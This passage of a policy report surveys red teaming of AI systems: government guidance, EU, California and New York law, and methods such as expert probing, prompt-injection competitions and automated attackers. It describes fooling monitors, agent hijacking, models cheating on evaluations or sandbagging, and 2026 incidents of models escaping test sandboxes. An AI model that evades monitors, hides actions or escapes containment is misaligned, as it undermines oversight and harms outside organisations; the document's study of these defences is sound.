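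Red teams can also target the monitoring itself. Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. A team can validate a monitor without an adversary by replaying known cases and counting how many it flags, but this can mislead if the cases are too easy. The Cybench study's AI reviewer would have looked reliable if tested only on short transcripts, whereas a red team trying to fool it would have had good reason to try a long one.

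There is no settled method for this kind of validation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that it is poorly understood how well they work and where they fail. It adds that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. The US agencies are right to ask for validated monitors, but for now each organisation has to decide for itself what counts as adequate evidence.

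**People and AI systems as attackers.** Practice 1.9 calls for red teaming by both people and AI systems, but says organisations should use AI red-teamers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. An AI red-teamer is itself an agent and may attack something outside the exercise. The agencies leave AI red teaming of critical systems to future work.

If AI systems can find weaknesses that people miss, this restriction means that the controls on the most critical systems will be tested only against weaker attackers and may face stronger ones later. A developer could reduce this problem by letting the AI attack a faithful copy of the critical system that has no route to the original. Without such a copy, I expect people would test more slowly and cover less, but the agencies' caution still seems sensible given what AI agents did in 2026.

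**Timing.** The red teaming should happen before an organisation deploys a control measure, which is early enough to change the design. Practice 1.9 sets no interval for repeating the work, but the agencies want organisations to consult and apply the practices continuously, and practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume after an incident. A cautious developer would also repeat the red teaming for each new model, because an existing control can become inadequate when the organisation puts a more capable model behind it.

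Practice 1.9 doesn't specify what a red team may see, such as a control's source code or a monitor's alert threshold. Practice 1.1 would limit an AI red-teamer, like any other agent, to the access its task requires. If the task is to break a control, someone has to decide how much access that requires, and too little could make a weak control look strong.

**Reporting.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. They are meant for managing incidents, and it isn't obvious whether they also apply to a red team's findings. The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. If a red team finds a hole in a gateway before any agent has used the hole, that could be a near-miss, or it could be only a defect, because nothing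 has occurred yet. If such findings count as near-misses, the most thorough red teams will produce the most of them, which may make their employers look careless. If they don't count, other developers with the same gateway may never hear about the hole.

The agencies' guidance suggests that organisations should fix the problems their red teams report. It tags practice 1.9 with the same NIST Cybersecurity Framework code as incident drills, and the framework uses that code for improvements that an organisation identifies through tests and exercises. Practice 2.4 separately asks developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, which could bring in people who have no stake in the design.

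The agencies also use "rules of engagement", a red team's term for the limits on its own attack, to mean limits on the agent under test. In Practice 1.3, they ask developers to give an agent instructions that state its task's scope and any rules of engagement. A red team that uses AI attackers needs both sets of limits.

### Agents in ordinary use

Most organisations will never test a frontier model, but will buy an agent and connect it to their email or accounts. The main joint guidance for them is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC-NZ, 2026). Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published it on 1 May 2026 for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). ASD presents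 its later guidance on testing environments as a complement to the joint guidance.

The six agencies concentrate on agents built on large language models. They consider threats to these systems, vulnerabilities within them, and risks from the agents' own behaviour, including risks that enter through components, connections to other systems and later use. For example, a criminal might send a false invoice to an agent that pays invoices, or the agent might pay a genuine supplier twice because it misread its instructions. The second problem involves no attacker, but the guidance covers both, so a red team that planned only for criminals would miss some of the risks in scope.

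Some of these agents will work in places where mistakes are dangerous. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents support mission-critical systems in critical infrastructure and defence. The US agencies would presumably hesitate to let an AI red team test such systems.

In its own July 2026 advice on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends that organisations carry out "regular red teaming, adversarial testing and security assessments", among other measures. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* repeats the list but does not specify what to red-team or distinguish red teaming from adversarial testing.

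The same list includes continuous monitoring and comprehensive logging as items separate from red teaming. An organisation could do everything on the list with a red team that attacks only the agent and never tests the monitor. Asking for red teaming of the monitoring too would have been a small addition, and it would have closed this gap.

ASD recommends overlapping layers of security that cover user inputs, tool integrations, data sources, model outputs and communications between agents. A red team could use this as a starting list of what to test. ASD also recommends deploying agents progressively, so that an agent gains autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Red-team findings can then inform decisions about how much autonomy to allow. If the team gets an agent to misuse a payment tool, for example, the organisation can keep requiring human approval for payments until it has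 fixed the fault.

### AI systems under the UK code

The UK government instead started with the security of AI systems in general. Its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice contains thirteen principles. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code. The government also commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to show how organisations might apply the code, and officials from the responsible department and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed each version. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through cases that range from a council's planning chatbot to a company that develops its own multimodal model.

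The guide is about protecting AI systems from attack. Sotiropoulos puts the misuse of AI out of scope, while noting that good security also makes misuse harder. Stealing a bank's model is a security matter, but getting a chatbot to write propaganda could count as both misuse and an attack. The guide's definition of prompt injection covers prompts that exploit a vulnerability to produce "unintended or harmful outputs", which would include many attempts to get past a trained refusal. Before starting, a red team working under the code would need to agree with its client whether harmful answers count as findings.

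The code can apply to monitors and scorers even where they aren't named. Sotiropoulos defines an evasion attack as one in which an adversary manipulates input to make an AI system produce incorrect output without changing the underlying model. An AI model that reviews transcripts is also an AI system, and an agent whose actions lead that model to a wrong verdict has done something very similar. Operators could therefore put the monitor through the same security tests as their main product. The code applies less well to a faulty benchmark or an alert that nobody reads, because those failures come from how a task is designed or how staff are organised.

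The guide is more helpful than most on timing. Principle 9, on testing and evaluation, is part of the development phase, but Sotiropoulos calls it very important for deployment too. He explains that "regularly" depends on risk and operational needs, and can mean anything from continuous, daily or weekly work where risk is high to quarterly or annual work where it is low. A company that changes its monitor every week but red-teams it once a year will test about one version in 52.

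Sotiropoulos says that organisations can use the guide to define test scenarios and develop a test plan. He leaves out how to verify that an organisation has met each provision because standards bodies have their own process for that. Organisations don't have to follow his examples and may satisfy the code by other means. So two companies could follow the same provision with very different tests, and an outsider would have no agreed way to judge between them.

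### US military systems

The US Defense Department can require more, because it owns many of the systems and can refuse to authorise them. DoD (2025) describes its 14 July 2025 guide to AI cyber security as "tailoring guidance and best practices". The guide covers AI systems that the department operates or that contractors operate on its behalf. Readers choose from a long list of security measures based on what is appropriate and feasible for their system.

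That choice has limits, because all of the department's systems still need assessment and authorisation, and separate policy requires its organisations to select and implement security controls. Those controls come from a NIST catalogue, which includes the red team exercise described in the first section. Whether an AI system needs such an exercise depends on which controls its owner has to select. An owner who departs from the usual set must record the change in the system's security plan, so that the authorising official can see it.

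If a departure leaves a cyber security risk without a remedy, the owner must track the risk and close it through a formal plan with milestones. A red-team finding that entered this process would have an owner and a record, and a senior official would have reason to ask about it. If a company has only been told to "conduct red teaming", the same finding could go unread.

The guide also covers systems after deployment, and DoD matches threats to security measures for the monitoring stage as well as for design, development and use. It relies heavily on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. A catalogue gives a red team a starting point and shared terms for describing its findings. But it can only contain attacks that someone has already thought of, so a team that stops after testing every entry can miss new ones. Microsoft's red team saw the same weakness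 in safety benchmarks.

The department applies the guide to new systems first. The guide isn't retroactive, but owners should use it where feasible when they update an existing system, and should apply it during the annual review of controls.

Another office in the department sets expectations for how well an AI system performs, but the authorising official is supposed to consider test and evaluation results together with the security assessment. Suppose a target-recognition system scores 98% because its test images also appeared in its training data. The security team may find nothing wrong, because nobody has broken into the system, and the official will still approve it partly because of the false score. Someone has to be responsible for attacking the evaluation itself, and each office could easily assume that the other is doing it.

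### How much force the wording has

Much of the guidance is written in the imperative, even when it is not binding. "Conduct threat modelling" is Australian advice, and "limit SI agent access" comes from a voluntary American document. It is therefore safest to check a document's status before interpreting its verbs.

| Guidance | Status | What it covers | Red teaming, or the nearest thing to it |
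|---|---|---|---|
| ASD, November 2026 | Advice | Environments for higher-risk cyber tests | Model threats; test emergency shutdown |
| Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026 | Advice | Agents in cyber defence | "Regular red teaming", with no target in the item |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Voluntary | Training and evaluation of capable agents | Red-team control measures before deployment |
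| NCSC-NZ and five partners, May 2026 | Advice | Agents from design to operation | Best practices for securing agents |
| Sotiropoulos, on the UK code | Voluntary | Security of AI systems generally | Help with test scenarios and a test plan |
| DoD, July 2025 | Guidance that cites binding policy | AI systems the department uses | Choose controls; assessment and authorisation are compulsory |

The Defense Department's requirement for assessment and authorisation is the closest thing to a "must" in the table. The department's guide also uses all three levels close together: organisations *must* protect the integrity and confidentiality of AI systems and their data, system owners *should* use the guide to plan their controls, and the department's component organisations *may* meet cyber security requirements as they choose, within existing policy. Quoting only the first or last of these would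 misrepresent how strict the guide is.

The UK code is voluntary, but Sotiropoulos writes that organisations "are expected to" follow its recommendations unless these don't apply to their type of model. The guide sets out no penalty for organisations that don't follow them. A customer could still ask a supplier why it had not met a provision, and might choose another supplier if the answer was poor.

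The US agencies ask for strict lists of permitted network destinations only "where possible", so a developer whose test needs the open internet could claim that a strict list isn't possible. The restriction on AI red-teamers has no such qualification. It is one of the most firmly worded parts of the agencies' advice on controls, though it isn't binding.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices that the institute considers most urgent. AISI offers to develop them with industry. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. If so, a red team that starts work just before release would be too late for some of those risks.

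AISI says it does not seek to mandate requirements, but it hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards. The UK code developed this way, starting as voluntary national advice and becoming the basis for an ETSI specification. One reason to wait is that a standard written in 2026 might lock in a method of testing monitors that turns out not to work. But in the meantime, developers who skip the work face no consequence under this guidance.

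### What "red teaming" covers

An organisation told to red-team its AI may struggle to learn from the guidance what would satisfy the request. The definitions section of the US agencies' *Key Practices* covers agents, control incidents and near-misses, but not red teaming. Sotiropoulos's own list of terms, which runs from "adversarial AI" to "threat modelling", has no entry for it either, although he also adopts the terms in the code. ASD's July recommendation includes red teaming in a list without explaining it.

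Three companies that each run a customer-service agent could all report that they had carried out red teaming, even if their tests were very different. The first might ask two employees to spend an afternoon trying to make the agent swear. The second might hire security testers to break out of the container in which the agent runs. The third might stage harmful actions and count how many its monitor flags and how many its staff stop in time. Only the third company would learn anything about its miss rate.

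Existing definitions don't settle whether attacking an evaluation or a monitor counts as red teaming. Sinha and colleagues' *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes a red team as one that simulates adversary attacks to help defenders find effective strategies "in a real-world operational setting". That excludes casual testing that simulates no serious adversary. Read strictly, it also excludes the pre-deployment attacks on controls that the US agencies want. President Biden's revoked executive order did allow for testing in a controlled environment, but its aim was to find flaws in "an AI system", and people can disagree about whether a scoring program or a queue of unread alerts is part of one.

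The US agencies partly avoid the problem by naming the control measures as the target. A developer who reads practice 1.9 may not know exactly what "red-team" means, but does know that a short session of rude prompts would not test those measures. ASD did not name a target in July, though it could have done so with a few more words.

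## Which red teaming duties are binding

The European Commission can fine a developer that has not red teamed its most capable models. California can fine one that does not test its models as it publicly promised, and New York will be able to do the same from January 2027. A developer faces no fine for ignoring the advice in the previous section. The White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026 are promises with no penalty for breaking them.

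| Law or pledge | Maximum penalty | Attacking the model | Testing the evaluations | Testing the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Required | Implied | Absent |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | None of its own | Required for safeguards the developer relies on | Implied, in some detail | Implied |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only if the developer has promised it | Absent | Implied |
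| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Only if the developer has promised it | Absent | Implied |
| White House accord | None | Absent from the announced deadlines | Absent so far | Implied |
| Paris Call | None | Implied, through outside testing "where appropriate" | Absent from the main promises | Absent from the main promises |

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

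Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the text, gives the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, though they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

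These companies must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. An annex to the Act gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, so a developer could choose another method, but it must do some adversarial testing. An undocumented exercise would not satisfy the article even if it found serious faults.

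The duty is to attack "the model", not the evaluations or monitoring around it. The requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation gives developers some reason to check their evaluations too. Two government institutes have now published how often models cheat on their tests, so a developer that never looked for cheating would struggle to show that its evaluations were state of the art. But it could look for cheating without asking anyone to attack the evaluations.

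The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. A developer therefore still risks a fine if it withholds its test results.

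Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

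### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 duties. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Breaking the code carries no separate fine, but a signatory that broke it would lose much of its evidence that it had met Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

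The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which lists red teaming as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Signatories can choose among these methods, but they must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour.

The chapter is stricter about safeguards, which must be robust enough "under adversarial pressure". Signatories must test this, and the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be. The chapter gives monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, so a signatory that relies partly on such a monitor to justify a release has to test it under attack. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a duty to red-team monitoring. It is less clear whether the duty extends to the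 staff who answer the alerts, although signatories must consider how far a safeguard works as planned, and a monitor doesn't work as planned if nobody reads its alerts.

Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that their results are as accurate as possible and free of methodological flaws. They must also be reproducible and give a fair indication of how the model behaves outside the test. Suggested ways to show internal validity include reading transcripts closely, repeating runs under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data. The people who built the evaluation could do all of this themselves, so the chapter implies that someone should check the evaluation but does not require an adversary to try to break it.

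The chapter has specific rules about scores that are too low, but it covers scores inflated by cheating only under its general requirement for accuracy. Signatories must minimise the risk of weak elicitation and sandbagging, and must match the effort a realistic attacker would put into getting the most out of the model. This focus on low scores makes sense for a regulator worried about hidden dangerous abilities. It is less suitable when the score measures safety, because a safeguard can look strong only because the testers were weak.

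**Outside testers.** Signatories must normally bring in qualified evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally. They are exempt if the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for evaluators and found none. The evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its reasoning text. The chapter gives 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, far more than the 10 to 40 hours that each of GPT-4's outside testers worked.

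After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives a report on each model. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from every relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 14% of runs, as one did in AISI's cyber tests, five samples would include a cheated run about 53% of the time. If it cheated in 1% of runs, they would include one about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need them to check for rare faults.

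**Security.** Red teaming appears once more, in an appendix on protecting models from theft. Signatories should use "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check network and physical access. They may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, and they are exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model. The threats in this part of the chapter include an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company, and the listed defences include running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Red teaming the sandbox would therefore serve the appendix's purpose.

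Signatories must complete the full assessment before they put a model on the market. During development they can use lighter evaluations, which don't have to meet the appendix's standards for accuracy or outside testing. Those standards may therefore never apply to a research model that stays inside the company.

### Whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during tests. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026)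 reports that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence in two of the Act's exclusions. The first covers models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, applies the second exclusion to "product-oriented" testing, which describes much of what an AI company does.

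**The case against the Commission** starts from those words, because the break-ins happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service (reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He added that the law's drafters had not foreseen such escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something reaches the market.

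**The Commission considers** that the duties begin much earlier, at the start of a model's large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training), and last until the model is retired. Article 55 supports this to some extent, because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Some purely internal uses can also count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that their providers use only for minor internal processes, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

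An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower position, which Bot Mutiny also reproduces. The Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Other lawyers have looked for a middle reading. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways the Act could cover models that a company uses only internally, along with the objections to each, and argues that the Act's scope and its research exclusions can complement each other. This matters for the July break-in at Hugging Face because, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role in it to a research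 model that the company used only internally. A model that staff already use for daily work is harder to describe as a research project than one that exists only to be tested.

The lawyers seem to have the better reading for a model that never leaves the laboratory, since the Act explicitly excludes testing before release. The Commission's case is better for a model that the company later sells in the EU. Most adversarial testing has to happen before release to influence the release, so Article 55 would achieve little if the Commission could not ask afterwards how the developer had done it. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a developer must provide a secure test environment.

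Under the official's position, if two companies ran the same test in the same weak sandbox, only the one whose model escaped and affected the EU would have broken the law. A duty that depends on the outcome gives developers a reason to prevent escapes, but it gives the AI Office no way to act on a weak sandbox beforehand. In Stanciuc's account, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a reading that avoids this problem. A red team's report on the sandbox would then be useful evidence that the company had assessed the risk.

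The Commission already seems to apply the Act to some tests. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after models left a test environment in May 2026. That would make little sense if the reporting duty did not apply inside the laboratory.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, took effect in January 2026. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely mainly on disclosure, and neither mentions red teaming in its operative text.

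SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and how they use third parties to assess the risk and the measures against it. Before they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

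A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so developers write much of their own duty. California's attorney general can hold a developer to a promise of expert red teaming before every release, but has little to enforce against a developer that promises only "appropriate testing". A lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The size of the penalty is another weakness, since the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

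SB 53 comes closer to monitoring than to evaluation. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, which is hard to do credibly without having tested that oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count, so a company doesn't have to report its own red team's success in such an exercise.

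The law does not require developers to test their evaluations, but it does prohibit them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore break the law by publishing a reassuring score when it knew the scorer was broken. A company that had never checked the scorer would have a better defence, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

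The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, making it much easier for an outsider to find a faulty evaluation. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

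### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

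The auditors will therefore start work before they have a common standard to audit against. They may also never test a system by attacking it, since auditors usually don't. A company's internal controls presumably include monitoring its own agents, so an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence that the monitoring works. How the January standards define an adequate control could determine whether a written policy is enough or the company must stage bad actions and count how many it catches. The deadlines include nothing similar for evaluations.

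Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. A company could let an outsider run a benchmark, decline more demanding tests as inappropriate, and still meet the promise on testing.

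Either pledge could still become legally binding in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state could penalise a developer that included its promise of outside testing there and then broke it.

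## How red teams search for weaknesses

A developer that has to test its safeguards under attack, as the EU code requires, must still decide who will attack them and how. Most red teams follow a similar cycle, whether the target is a model, an evaluation or a monitor. They differ more in where the attacks come from: experts, members of the public, a program, or records of what a model has already done.

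### The working cycle

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for software developers, divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Some of these phases suit break-ins better than tests. "Persistence", for example, usually means keeping access after a break-in, which is of little use to someone checking a benchmark.

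A slightly different cycle works for all three targets. Suppose a red team is examining a test of hacking skill that requires an agent to exploit one particular flaw in a server.

1. **Threat model.** The team writes down who might attack, with what access and to what end. Here the attacker is the agent under test, which can use every tool in the test and is trying to get a pass.
2. **Hypothesis.** A team member reads the scoring code and suspects that the scorer awards a pass whenever the server goes down, whatever the cause.
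3. **Attempt.** The team takes the server down without using the flaw.
4. **Confirmation.** The scorer awards a pass. The team repeats the attempt from a clean copy to make sure that the first result wasn't an accident.
5. **Severity rating.** The team works out how many tasks use the scorer, whether models have already benefited, and what decisions depend on the score.
6. **Report.** The evaluation's owner gets a description detailed enough to reproduce the fault.
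7. **Repair.** The owner changes the scorer so that it looks for evidence of the particular flaw, and rescores old runs.
8. **Retest.** The team repeats its attempt, tries close variants, and checks that honest solutions still pass.

OWASP's list ends with remediation. A separate retest is worthwhile because a repair can fail or break something that used to work.

Confirmation and retesting are harder when the target is an AI model. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes Google's practice and notes that the same prompt can produce different responses at different times, so a few good results give less assurance than they would for ordinary software. If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten retries will all fail, and the team may wrongly conclude that the attack no longer works.

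Google also considers turning red-team findings into automated checks and new monitoring. A weakness found by hand can then become a test that runs on every later version, which frees the red team to look for new weaknesses.

### Expert probing

An expert first learns what the system is for and who uses it, then picks a failure that would matter and tries to produce it, changing the approach after each response. Judging the response often takes the most knowledge. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of scientists who helped assess how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Most other people couldn't tell a working protocol from one that only looked right.

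OpenAI found outside experts particularly valuable for testing models with new abilities or tools, where reliable benchmarks might not exist yet. Outsiders also reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Finding some failures takes local knowledge, and Siva Kumar (2026) reports in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that Microsoft has set up an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. AISI has a specialist team that red-teams the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

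**Hijacking an agent.** An attacker hijacks an agent by getting it to follow instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes an exercise with AISI's red team on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of the known attacks had succeeded against the model 11% of the time. The red team then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of tasks from a simulated workplace, and tested them on other tasks from the same workplace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

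Testing on held-back tasks matters because an attack can fit one task so closely that it fails on all others. These attacks also worked in three simulated settings, including a bank, that the red team hadn't used to develop them. The 11% measured how well the model resisted attacks that people had designed before it existed. The model is long out of date, but the exercise is still a good reason to distrust a low figure based only on old attacks.

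CAISI's results also show why red teams need a separate step for judging severity. The average success rate across five hijacking tasks was 57%, but one task was to send a harmless email to a stranger and another was to download and run a malicious program. A fix that stopped only the email would lower the average but leave the user almost as exposed.

The main drawback of expert probing is that it is slow and expensive. At the rates OpenAI paid GPT-4's outside testers, 50 people cost between $50,000 and $200,000, and the company would have to pay again for the next model. Experts also tend to look for the failures that others in their field already worry about, so a team made up only of biologists may not notice that the scorer is broken.

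### Public competitions

In a competition, the organiser builds the scenarios, decides what an attacker may change, and pays people who succeed. Gray Swan ran one on agent hijacking in late 2025 and analysed the results with CAISI, AISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

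Each scenario put an agent partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and let the participant write one piece of the outside material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program usually checked the action, and an AI model judged the reply. The requirement to hide the action makes the competition relevant to monitoring, since many users read only the final reply.

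Participants beat every model at least once. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks when the competition closed.

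Afterwards the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that attacks on robust models tend to carry over to weaker ones, but not the other way round.

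This suggests that a red team with little time should search for attacks on the most robust model it can get, then try the ones that work on other models. It also means that a strong model may not be secure just because it resists attacks collected from weak models. The exact percentages are less certain, partly because those for Opus 4.5 rest on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

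A large crowd is also less varied than its size suggests. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks exposed a serious weakness that was valuable to find, but they are closer to one discovery than to 63.

Competitions are good at finding many ways to cause a failure that the organiser has already thought of, but much worse at finding failures outside the organiser's scenarios. In this one, the organisers asked developers to switch off their filters, as AISI does for its cyber tests, so the results don't describe the finished products. Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, including the exact action they had to cause, but they had only one turn with the agent. A real attacker might be able to adapt over several.

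The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of building the scenarios and running the models. Later contests have grown. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists five more rounds between January and August 2026 and a separate bug bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies deploy. Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). An open contest is harder to arrange for an unpublished evaluation or a company's internal monitor, because the organiser would have to show strangers how it works.

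### Automated search

An automated red team is usually an AI model working in a loop. Its operators give it a goal, such as making an agent reveal private data, and decide which part of the agent's surroundings it may change. The attacking model writes an attempt. The testing software, called a harness, puts the attempt in the permitted place and runs the target agent, and a scorer records what happened. The attacking model uses the result to write a better attempt, and the loop repeats until the model succeeds or uses up its budget.

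A useful scorer has to check whether the agent took the forbidden action and whether the attempt stayed within the threat model. The second check matters because an attacking model can cheat just as a model under test can, for instance by changing a file that no real attacker could reach. When Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) built OpenAI's automated red-teamer, described in *GPT-Red*, they used programs and AI models to reject such attempts, which earned no reward.

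*Climbing the Hill* (2026) separates automated attacks by how much they learn. The simplest use fixed templates, which are easy to filter out. Others use an AI model to refine each attempt based on the last. The most ambitious train the attacking model itself, rewarding it when it succeeds. Training can stall because an attacking model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Two earlier methods failed against leading models for this reason.

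OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models that were simultaneously learning to resist its attacks. As GPT-Red improved, the models became harder to beat, so it had to keep finding new attacks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on a copy of Gray Swan's 2025 scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

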